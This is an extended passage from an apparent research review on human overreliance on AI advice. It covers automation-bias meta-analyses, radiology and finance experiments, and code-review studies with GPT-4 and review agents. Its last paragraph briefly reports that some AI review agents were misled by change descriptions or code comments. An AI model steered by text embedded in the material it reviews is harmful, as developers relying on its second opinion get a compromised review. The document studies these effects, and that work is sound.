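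People seem to have lost some of this gain by following good advice less often. The AI was wrong with low confidence about 10 of the 40 students, so gaining 7.4 points on those should raise overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. Overall accuracy was 61.9%, only 0.4 points higher than with a fixed time. People therefore probably did slightly worse on the other 30 students, though a difference this small may be chance. The group with extra time but no information about confidence followed the AI less often when its confidence was high, even when it was right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on its weakest predictions gave these people too low an opinion of it.

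### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can use its advice. For example, the tool may show advice only on request, make people wait for it, or ask for their own answer first. The best-known experiment is *To trust or to think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which used lay participants. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people in that experiment relied less on wrong advice when they had to give their own answer before seeing it.

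Fogliato and colleagues also describe other research in which cognitive forcing improved performance and reduced reliance on AI. If people followed a tool less and did better, they must have gained more by rejecting wrong advice than they lost by rejecting any correct advice. That balance depends on how often the tool was wrong. Cognitive forcing also took people more time and made them less willing to work with the AI. Professionals who can turn a tool off, or click through a delay without thinking, may benefit less from cognitive forcing than participants in an experiment.

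### The effort of correcting a mistake

People may know that a tool is wrong and still accept its suggestion because correcting it is tedious. That may be why participants in the randomised experiment with 2,784 people mentioned earlier made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues do not describe these participants as experts.

The effort of changing a label is separate from the effort of checking it. If a reviewer can accept a tool's "low severity" label with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, they may leave the label even after working out that it is wrong. More time to think or a better explanation would not help, because the reviewer already knows the answer. Making labels as easy to change as to accept should reduce these errors without discouraging anyone from accepting correct labels. It could also lead people to change correct labels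 more casually, so an experiment should count changes to both wrong and correct labels.

### Explanations for radiologists

Many tools explain their advice so that people can check the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of explaining advice to 101 American radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

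Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those who saw a list. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over working alone remained, but the other two advantages were no longer statistically significant.

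In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing the LLM's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. When the LLM was wrong, radiologists who saw this reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis, depending on whether the brief text with it was accurate. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's mistakes. In the maze experiments described earlier, explanations worked when they were easy to check, and several paragraphs of medical reasoning may not be.

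The extra accuracy therefore probably came mostly from cases where the LLM was right. It was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, versus 75% when it gave a single diagnosis), and radiologists may also have been more willing to accept a correct answer that came with reasons. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the LLM's accuracy, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the LLM was right, but it had no significant advantage in an analysis of only the cases where the LLM did equally well in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was about 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with a list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without the LLM.

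The list seemed to make wrong advice more persuasive. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. However, the first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and the additional wrong diagnoses may have been especially convincing. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the LLM.

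### A tool that sometimes gives no advice

A tool can abstain, or give no advice, in some cases. Abstaining when it is likely to be wrong could prevent harmful switches. Wolczynski and colleagues studied a different possible benefit, whether people pay more attention to the advice they do get. Their participants were the 455 lay people mentioned earlier, who made decisions about personal finance. The self-rated experts were the 115 of them who rated their own financial skill highest.

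Each participant made eight decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle four. The researchers told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be useful. The table shows how often people accepted the advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
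|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Others | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the other participants could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have kept helpful switches from declining. When the AI advised on every decision, experts whose first choice was poor accepted its advice 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. When the AI sometimes abstained, they accepted its advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

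Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance to a lighter mental burden. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (an average of 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), while the other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 points, which leaves most of the increase unexplained.

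The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether harmful switches became more or less common. People who are more willing to accept good advice may be more willing to accept bad advice too. That risk could be greater if they believe the tool gives advice only when the advice is useful. People who see the message "No advice available" know they have to decide alone. In code review, an empty review may instead look like a sign that the code is sound, so reviewers might respond to it quite differently.

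### Money for accuracy

If people accept wrong advice because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them for accuracy should help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this with lay people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

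In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In the last of these, the AI's answers appeared automatically, as they often do in search engines and code review. The table shows the average results from that experiment.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
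| No AI, no payment | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI, payment | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Payment reduced wrong answers among people who saw the AI's advice by 13 points. About half of that drop came from more right answers, and the rest from more decisions not to answer. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those who stood to gain or lose money consulted it less often. But payment removed only a small part of the harm. At the rates in the table, people would lose about 39 cents over six questions with the AI's advice and about 4 cents without it. Either group could avoid any loss by declining every question.

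The advice also made people more confident. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 76 out of 100 when the AI was available and 30 when it was not. A more confident code reviewer might approve a change instead of admitting uncertainty and asking a colleague who knows the code better.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, since the AI was almost always wrong. But participants may have judged it by their experience of other AI models, which are right about many things. When the researchers put the same questions to three more advanced models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments also included almost no correct advice, so they can't show whether people paid for correct answers would still switch to the AI's answer when it was right. If a tool is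 usually right, people who consult it less because mistakes cost them money might do worse.

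## Reviews that pool many experiments

Most experiments on AI advice are small, so a real effect can easily look like chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of several experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely, and it can compare types of tasks that no single experiment covers. But the average can mislead, because opposite effects cancel out. If a tool helps experts in half of the experiments and harms them equally in the other half, the average effect is zero.

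### Where the 26% estimate comes from

Later papers on automation bias cite an estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), but it comes from a literature review by Kate Goddard. Goddard and colleagues published the review as a journal article in 2012, and the full version is in Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012).

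Goddard screened 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies of people working with computerised decision support. More than three-quarters concerned health care or aviation. The 26% estimate uses only four of them, all from health care. In three of the four, by Hillson, Tsai and Southern and their colleagues, participants read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, by Sowan and colleagues, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, which is less obviously a test of advice.

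| Study | Wrong decisions with computer support | Wrong decisions without it | Increase in risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 24% (2% to 51%) |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 19% (−4% to 48%) |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 31% (−8% to 87%) |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 57% (5% to 137%) |
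| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 26% (11% to 44%) |

The effect was not statistically significant in two of the four studies, but the pooled effect is. The 26% is a relative increase, and the share of wrong decisions rose by about 12 percentage points. At that rate, people would have made about four-fifths of the wrong decisions without any advice, so blaming the advice for all of them would overstate its harm about fivefold.

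The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every decision as independent, although Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 physicians. Goddard chose the four studies for their quality and similar methods, but describes them as papers in which accuracy fell after wrong advice. Some other studies in the review looked for automation bias and found none. Four studies are too few to test for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. The evidence that wrong advice does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

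### Harmful switches in 6% to 11% of cases

Four other studies in Goddard's review compared clinicians' answers before and after they used a computer system, and found harmful switches in 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues present their 7% rate as consistent with this range, but the agreement means little because the studies tested different things. In the study that found 11%, physicians looked up answers in electronic resources of their own choice, so a tool did not necessarily suggest the wrong answers. None of the four studies measured how often clinicians would have changed right answers without the system.

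Like Rosbach and colleagues' 7%, these percentages are shares of all cases, so they understate how often clinicians gave up a right answer. In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards, with harmful switches in 7% of cases. So they lost about a quarter of their right answers and corrected about four in ten of their wrong ones. The study by Friedman and colleagues had the lowest rate, with harmful switches in 6% of cases and helpful ones in 12%, a net gain of 6 points. Goddard warns that automation bias can go unnoticed when researchers report only net gains like this.

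### Advice that is hard to check

Lyell and Coiera examined 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias when people had a single task as well as when they had several. Automation researchers had mostly believed that it occurs only when people handle several tasks at once, as pilots do. The single tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the tool's output was hard to verify. Code review fits this description when a reviewer has to trace a value through several files to check one comment.

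But tasks whose output is hard to verify are often difficult in other ways too, so people may make more mistakes on them even without advice. Few of the 40 studies reported a statistical comparison with a control condition, so the review can't show how much the difficulty of checking contributes. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence on this because they varied how hard the advice was to check.

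### Better than people alone but worse than the best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest of the earlier meta-analyses, covers more than the harm done by wrong advice. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

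Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis contains 370 effect sizes. Each is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other. The table compares people using AI with people alone, and with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

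| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Deciding | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The benefit over people alone is probably smaller than 0.64, because tests for publication bias suggest that studies finding such a benefit were more likely to be published. The same tests showed no sign of bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

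The averages are poor predictions for any particular tool. When the combination is compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone in 44% of comparisons. Neither the participants' expertise nor showing them the AI's explanations or confidence made a significant difference.

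In this analysis, deciding means choosing from a set of options or giving a number, and creating means producing an open-ended response. Code review includes both, since a reviewer approves or rejects the change and also writes comments. The gain of 0.19 for creating is encouraging but could be due to chance, although its difference from the result for deciding is statistically significant.

Part of that difference may also come from whether the person or the AI was stronger. People using AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks and by only 0.22 on decision tasks, which suggests that the AI was relatively weak at creating. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the effects of task type and of who was stronger separately, so they can't show how much each mattered. AI models have become much better at writing since mid-2023, so people may have lost the advantage they had then.

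### How a gain can contain both errors

Vaccaro and colleagues use experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong to illustrate that it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task. The experiments used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and people using it were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

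The bird result fits this explanation well. Accepting advice at random from a less accurate AI would have lowered people's accuracy, so they must have been selective about which advice they accepted. If their errors were independent of the AI's, even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given only about 95% accuracy.

People could have achieved the hotel result without such skill. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they could have scored 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. Over 100 hotel reviews, they would have gained about 26 right answers by accepting good advice and lost about 12 by accepting bad advice. They would also have missed about 7 right answers by rejecting good advice. Accuracy would have risen by 14 points despite both overreliance and underreliance. The real participants may have behaved differently, but the average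 gain alone can't rule this pattern out.

One way to avoid these mistakes is to take the choice away from the person. Hemmer and colleagues had an AI model classify the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and send the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But only four of the 370 effect sizes involved a division of labour fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

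### Physicians who scored lower than their tool

A tool can be much better than its users at a task and still hardly help them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, its median score was 92%.

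Overreliance can't easily explain this result, because physicians who copied the LLM's answers, which scored 92%, would have done far better than 76%. The physicians in the study seem to have used the LLM too little, either by rejecting good advice or by never asking for it. This is an inference, since Goh and colleagues did not report how often physicians saw a correct suggestion and rejected it.

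The physicians may also have received worse answers than the researchers did. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while nine of the 25 physicians with access had used the LLM at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. If poor prompts were the main cause, encouraging physicians to trust the answers more would not help much. Researchers could use the saved conversations to check which explanation is right, by counting how often the LLM gave a correct diagnosis that the physician then left out.

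The scoring may have favoured the LLM too. Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis, for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, and for suggesting next steps. An LLM can complete such a form thoroughly in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave out details that seem obvious. The LLM's lead is also uncertain, since it answered the six cases only three times. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

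### Later meta-analyses

More recent experiments have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis from the same research group as Vaccaro and colleagues, contains 1,955 effect sizes comparing people using AI with people alone. The average gain is 0.53, similar to the earlier 0.64, although the earlier experiments mostly used older, non-generative AI. Only 171 effect sizes also allow a comparison with the AI alone. In these, people using AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52 below).

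The earlier analysis found a hint of progress, from a loss of 0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to a gain of 0.11 in those from 2023. The new average gives little support to that trend. But if AI now outperforms people more often, the average could fall even while people get better at using it. Most of the 1,955 effect sizes also lack a comparison with AI alone, so nobody can tell whether people in those experiments would have done better by simply accepting the tool's answer.

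In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that typical experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included at least one condition where participants learned the right answer after each case.

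Feedback appeared to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With both explanations and feedback, people using AI scored 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI working alone, though the interval around this estimate includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below that benchmark. This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since people who never learn the right answer can't tell which explanations to trust.

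The evidence for this is still limited. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both features, and no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If Berger and colleagues are right, the slow feedback that code reviewers get makes it hard for them to learn when to trust a tool. A team could give them faster feedback by adding past changes whose defects are already known to their reviews.

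### Few studies of software

These reviews contain little evidence about programmers. Goddard sorted studies into health care, aviation, the military, general research on computer use and "other", with no category for software. Vaccaro and colleagues give no separate result for software either. Berger and colleagues mention writing code among the tasks in Vaccaro's analysis, but that is an open-ended task, and all such tasks together supplied only 34 of the 370 effect sizes.

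Writing code with AI also differs from reviewing code with it. A programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion may find out within minutes, when the program fails to run, but a reviewer who accepts a wrong "ready to approve" verdict usually gets no such signal. The requirement to measure the AI alone also favours tasks with a clear score, such as classifying images, over code reviews in which people disagree about what counts as a problem. Estimates for code review therefore have to come from experiments on programmers.

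## Experiments on code review with a tool's comments

Programmers were prone to anchoring long before AI tools reviewed their code. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) asked 410 developers from 15 companies how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. Before answering, about half had to say whether the figure was more than 1, and the rest whether it was less than 200. With the most extreme answers excluded, developers asked about 200 gave estimates that were about 60 lines an hour higher on average. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups had probably been about equally productive.

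Some of the developers had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive biases, including anchoring. Among developers asked about 200 lines, the median estimate was 30 for those who had attended and 100 for those who hadn't. Among those asked about 1 line, the median was 10 in both groups. The workshop probably helped, although attendance wasn't random and differences between companies may explain part of the gap. Even among developers who had attended, the median estimate was three times as high for those asked about 200 lines as for those asked about 1.

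Anchors can also change how programmers judge code. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 software engineering students three pieces of Java code, each with an invented score for how hard it was to understand. Some students always saw a score of 4 out of 10, and they rated the code 5.1 on average. The others always saw an 8 and rated the same code 6.9. The scores made no detectable difference to how quickly and correctly the students worked out what the code did, so they seem to have changed the students' opinions but not their understanding. However, the researchers had used a warm-up example to make the score look reliable, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to that.

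*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) reports a follow-up with 256 participants, 50 of them professionals, in which participants were given the score before they saw the code. Those who were told the code was hard still rated it as harder, and this affected professionals as well as students. A tool's severity labels could have the same effect, but a reviewer also has to find the defects, and a rating experiment can't show how comments affect that search.

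### A colleague's comment

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an existing comment distracts reviewers from other bugs. Each of the 85 participants, mostly experienced developers, reviewed one of two short Java changes. Both changes contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers counted how many participants found the other two bugs.

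In one change, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") value passed in from elsewhere in the program. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume the code that passes the value has already checked it. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that made the program return the wrong answer.

| | Found by developers who saw the comment | Found by developers who saw no comment |
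|---|---|---|
| Null-check comment: matching bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null-check comment: other type of bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner-case comment: matching bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner-case comment: other type of bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from others. The first half of that conclusion is well supported. A comment about null values prompted developers to look for something they normally ignore, whereas most were probably already looking for corner cases.

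The evidence that comments don't distract is weaker. In both changes, developers who saw the comment found the other type of bug less often. The combined drop was about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 30-point drop to a 9-point rise. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably have revealed only a trivial effect. But if the drop from 82% to 67% in the first change were real, it would matter to most teams.

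Developers' own impressions don't help much in judging how a comment affected them. Half of those who found the matching bug after seeing the corner-case comment said the comment had influenced them extremely, although it had no significant effect on how many people found that bug. Shepperd and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in earlier research, where a customer's uninformed guess strongly affected professionals' time estimates, but the professionals said it had affected them little or not at all.

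It is probably more reassuring when an AI tool makes no further comments than when a colleague makes none, because the tool usually covers the whole change, while a colleague who has left one comment may not have read the rest.

### Starting from GPT-4's review

The main experiment on AI comments in code review is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024). Its 29 participants averaged 11 years of programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed small programs such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the 12 versions contained 48 planted defects in total. Some were logic errors, but most were maintainability problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program.

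The researchers asked each developer for three reviews of different programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **No tool.** The developer wrote a review from scratch.
- **GPT-4's review.** The developer started with comments that GPT-4 had produced from a simple request for a detailed review, and could keep, change or delete them and add others.
- **Complete review.** The developer started with comments that covered every planted defect. The researchers had written these and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told developers that they were generated automatically.

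Not everyone finished, so Tufano and colleagues analysed 72 reviews, selected to give each condition 24 reviews of the same programs. The figures are averages per review unless marked otherwise in the table.

| | No tool | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
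| Planted defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those without a tool, but found no more of the planted defects. GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of those defects, so developers seem to have found very few others.

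The additional issues were mostly minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted defects averaged 2.2, other issues found by unaided developers averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The two raters often disagreed by one point, so small differences between these averages mean little. One GPT-4 comment described a method's logic as sound and suggested adding explanatory comments, which both raters considered unimportant. Yet GPT-4 missed a serious bug in which a program meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

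The tool didn't save time either. Reviews took somewhat longer with supplied comments, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who started from scratch. Even correct comments take time to check. Confidence barely differed between conditions, unlike in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, where access to an AI made people much more confident.

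### How many comments developers kept

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but the average of 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8 raised is only 81%. The 89% is probably the average of each review's percentage, whereas the 81% is the share of all issues pooled together. If one developer kept all 4 issues in a review and another kept 11 of 14, their percentages would average 89%, but together they would have kept 15 of 18 issues, or 83%. GPT-4's reviews contained between 0 and 14 issues, so the two methods could easily give different results.

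Neither figure measures overreliance. The researchers didn't plant any false comments, and a developer who keeps a correct but trivial comment has not been misled. Keeping a comment in an experiment also creates almost no work, because nobody then has to change the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in live projects adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'.

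### Anchoring or overlap

Tufano and colleagues think that seeing GPT-4's review biased developers, who then barely looked for anything else. To test this explanation, it helps to work out how many defects the developers would have found if the review had not affected their search.

Developers without a tool found 50% of the planted defects, and GPT-4 found 42%. If the developers' and GPT-4's findings were independent, both would miss 50% × 58%, or 29%, of the defects. Developers who searched as usual and kept GPT-4's comments would then have found about 71%. Developers who were given the comments actually found 50%. If they kept every planted defect that GPT-4 had found, then out of every 100 defects they found only 8 of the 58 it had missed, or about 14%.

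That looks like strong anchoring, but it could also be overlap between the defects GPT-4 finds and those developers find on their own. If GPT-4 finds only defects that developers would have found anyway, its review adds nothing, and developers who search as usual will still find 50%. Complete overlap is unlikely because every unaided developer would have to find every planted defect that GPT-4 found. Partial overlap is much more plausible because some defects are easier for everyone to find. The table shows what developers with GPT-4's review should have found at different degrees of overlap if the review had not affected their search.

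| Share of GPT-4's finds that unaided developers also find | Share of GPT-4's misses that unaided developers find | Expected total with GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 36% | 63% |
| 90% | 21% | 54% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 14% | 50% |

Overlap alone can explain the 50% result only if unaided developers find nearly everything that GPT-4 finds. But the 50% is uncertain. In Tufano and colleagues' regression, the odds of finding a planted defect were almost the same with and without GPT-4's review, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about half the odds to about twice the odds. If unaided developers find a defect half the time, the true rate with GPT-4's review could be from about 33% to 66%. The experiment is therefore compatible with substantial anchoring, but also with moderate overlap and no anchoring.

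The comparison is even rougher because it uses medians. Most programs had only a few planted defects, and in a program with two, a developer can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Some developers may also have deleted correct comments, which would be underreliance rather than anchoring. If they rejected 15% of GPT-4's comments about planted defects, the expected total under independence would fall from 71% to about 65%.

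Tufano and colleagues published their data, so a researcher should be able to narrow this down by taking the planted defects that GPT-4 missed and counting how many the unaided developers found. If they found about half, GPT-4's review probably did discourage developers from searching. If they found only about 14%, those defects were simply hard to find.

### Where developers commented

The locations of developers' comments are better evidence for anchoring. Across 24 reviews, developers without a tool commented on 484 different lines. Those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, 23% fewer, even though they reported more issues. In the Java version of the number converter, three developers without a tool raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three developers who had GPT-4's review.

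Some of this similarity was inevitable, because everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments. But shared comments alone shouldn't reduce the total number of lines commented on. If developers had searched as usual and kept the supplied comments, together they should have commented on at least about 484 lines. They commented on 371, which suggests that they raised fewer issues elsewhere.

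However, the number of lines covered by comments is only a rough guide to attention. A comment attached to a whole method can cover dozens of lines, while another comment about the same problem covers one. If unaided developers tended to select longer passages, they would cover more lines without searching more widely. The average number of lines covered in a single review did not differ clearly between conditions. Two groups of unaided developers might also differ by 100 lines by chance, and the experiment had only one such group. Developers can also read a line carefully without commenting on it.

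The number of issues reported is some evidence that developers given the complete review, which listed every planted defect, did not simply search less. They kept its four issues and added 5.6 of their own. The programs had an average of four planted defects per review, so unaided developers probably reported about two of those and 5.7 other issues.

The developers didn't spend less time on the review either, so they probably didn't stop early. The results fit better with the idea that the comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code, where they then found other things to mention. Eye tracking, as in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, could test this directly.

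### Reviewing first, then seeing the comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before looking at the tool's comments. They did not test this order. Adding it as a fourth condition would have helped to separate anchoring from overlap.

Developers in that condition would submit a review, then see GPT-4's comments and add any issues they had missed. Their first review would show what they could find alone, and comparing it with GPT-4's review would show the overlap directly, for the same people and programs. For example, they might find 50% of planted defects alone and 65% after seeing the comments, while developers who saw the comments from the start found 50%. The overlap would then be partial, and showing the comments early would have reduced the share of defects found by 15 percentage points.

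The researchers would also need a control group that takes a second look without comments. An experiment the same size as the original would have a fair chance of detecting a difference of 20 points, but would probably miss one of 10.

Late comments may also be easier to ignore. Radiologists who had already answered rarely changed their minds after seeing an AI's advice. Code reviewers might be more receptive if they haven't yet approved the change, since they can add a missed defect to their list without admitting that an earlier verdict was wrong.

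### Comments upfront or on request

Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or a direct replication of the original. The closest recent study, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), compared an AI assistant whose comments appear at the start with one that developers have to ask for comments. The researchers built both versions for WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. They built the on-request version partly because of evidence that highlighted lines can make reviewers miss problems elsewhere.

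Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests of similar size, one with each version of the assistant. The upfront version summarized the changes and listed possible problems before the employee began. The other version only answered the employee's questions. The researchers varied which version went with which pull request, watched the sessions and interviewed the employees afterwards.

Most participants preferred the upfront version, particularly for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted more control. One participant worried about becoming "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else while focusing on them. As a compromise, the same person suggested getting a summary of what the code does, looking for problems alone, and only then asking the assistant whether there are any more. That would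 give the reviewer the context they need without influencing where they look for defects. A summary can still mislead if it describes what the author meant the code to do rather than what it does.

The researchers did not count the defects people found, so the study shows what employees liked but not which version led to better reviews. Employees could easily like a version that led to worse reviews, because an upfront list makes a review feel easier and people don't know about the defects it leads them to overlook.

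Another employee thought the upfront version would help most with colleagues who skim a change and write that it looks good. This is plausible even if anchoring is strong. Suppose a tool finds 42% of defects. A careless reviewer who finds 10% alone would do much better by keeping the tool's comments and looking no further, but a careful reviewer who finds 70% alone would do much worse. The average across both could show no effect, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, even if the tool helped some reviewers and harmed others.

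### What current tools find

AI tools have improved considerably since Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. These agents can search a whole project and run its code. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people discovered the rest only later. The agents weren't told that the changes contained bugs.

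The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the benchmark consists of bugs, while most of the defects Tufano and colleagues planted concerned maintainability. The agents were better than human reviewers at catching severe bugs but worse at catching maintainability problems.

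Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that can't be seen in the changed lines alone. They were up to 25.5% less successful on another 800 bugs from two large company codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. Some agents were also misled by descriptions of a change or by comments in the code. Human reviewers may well be misled by the same descriptions, in which case the agent's second opinion protects them less than its overall record suggests.

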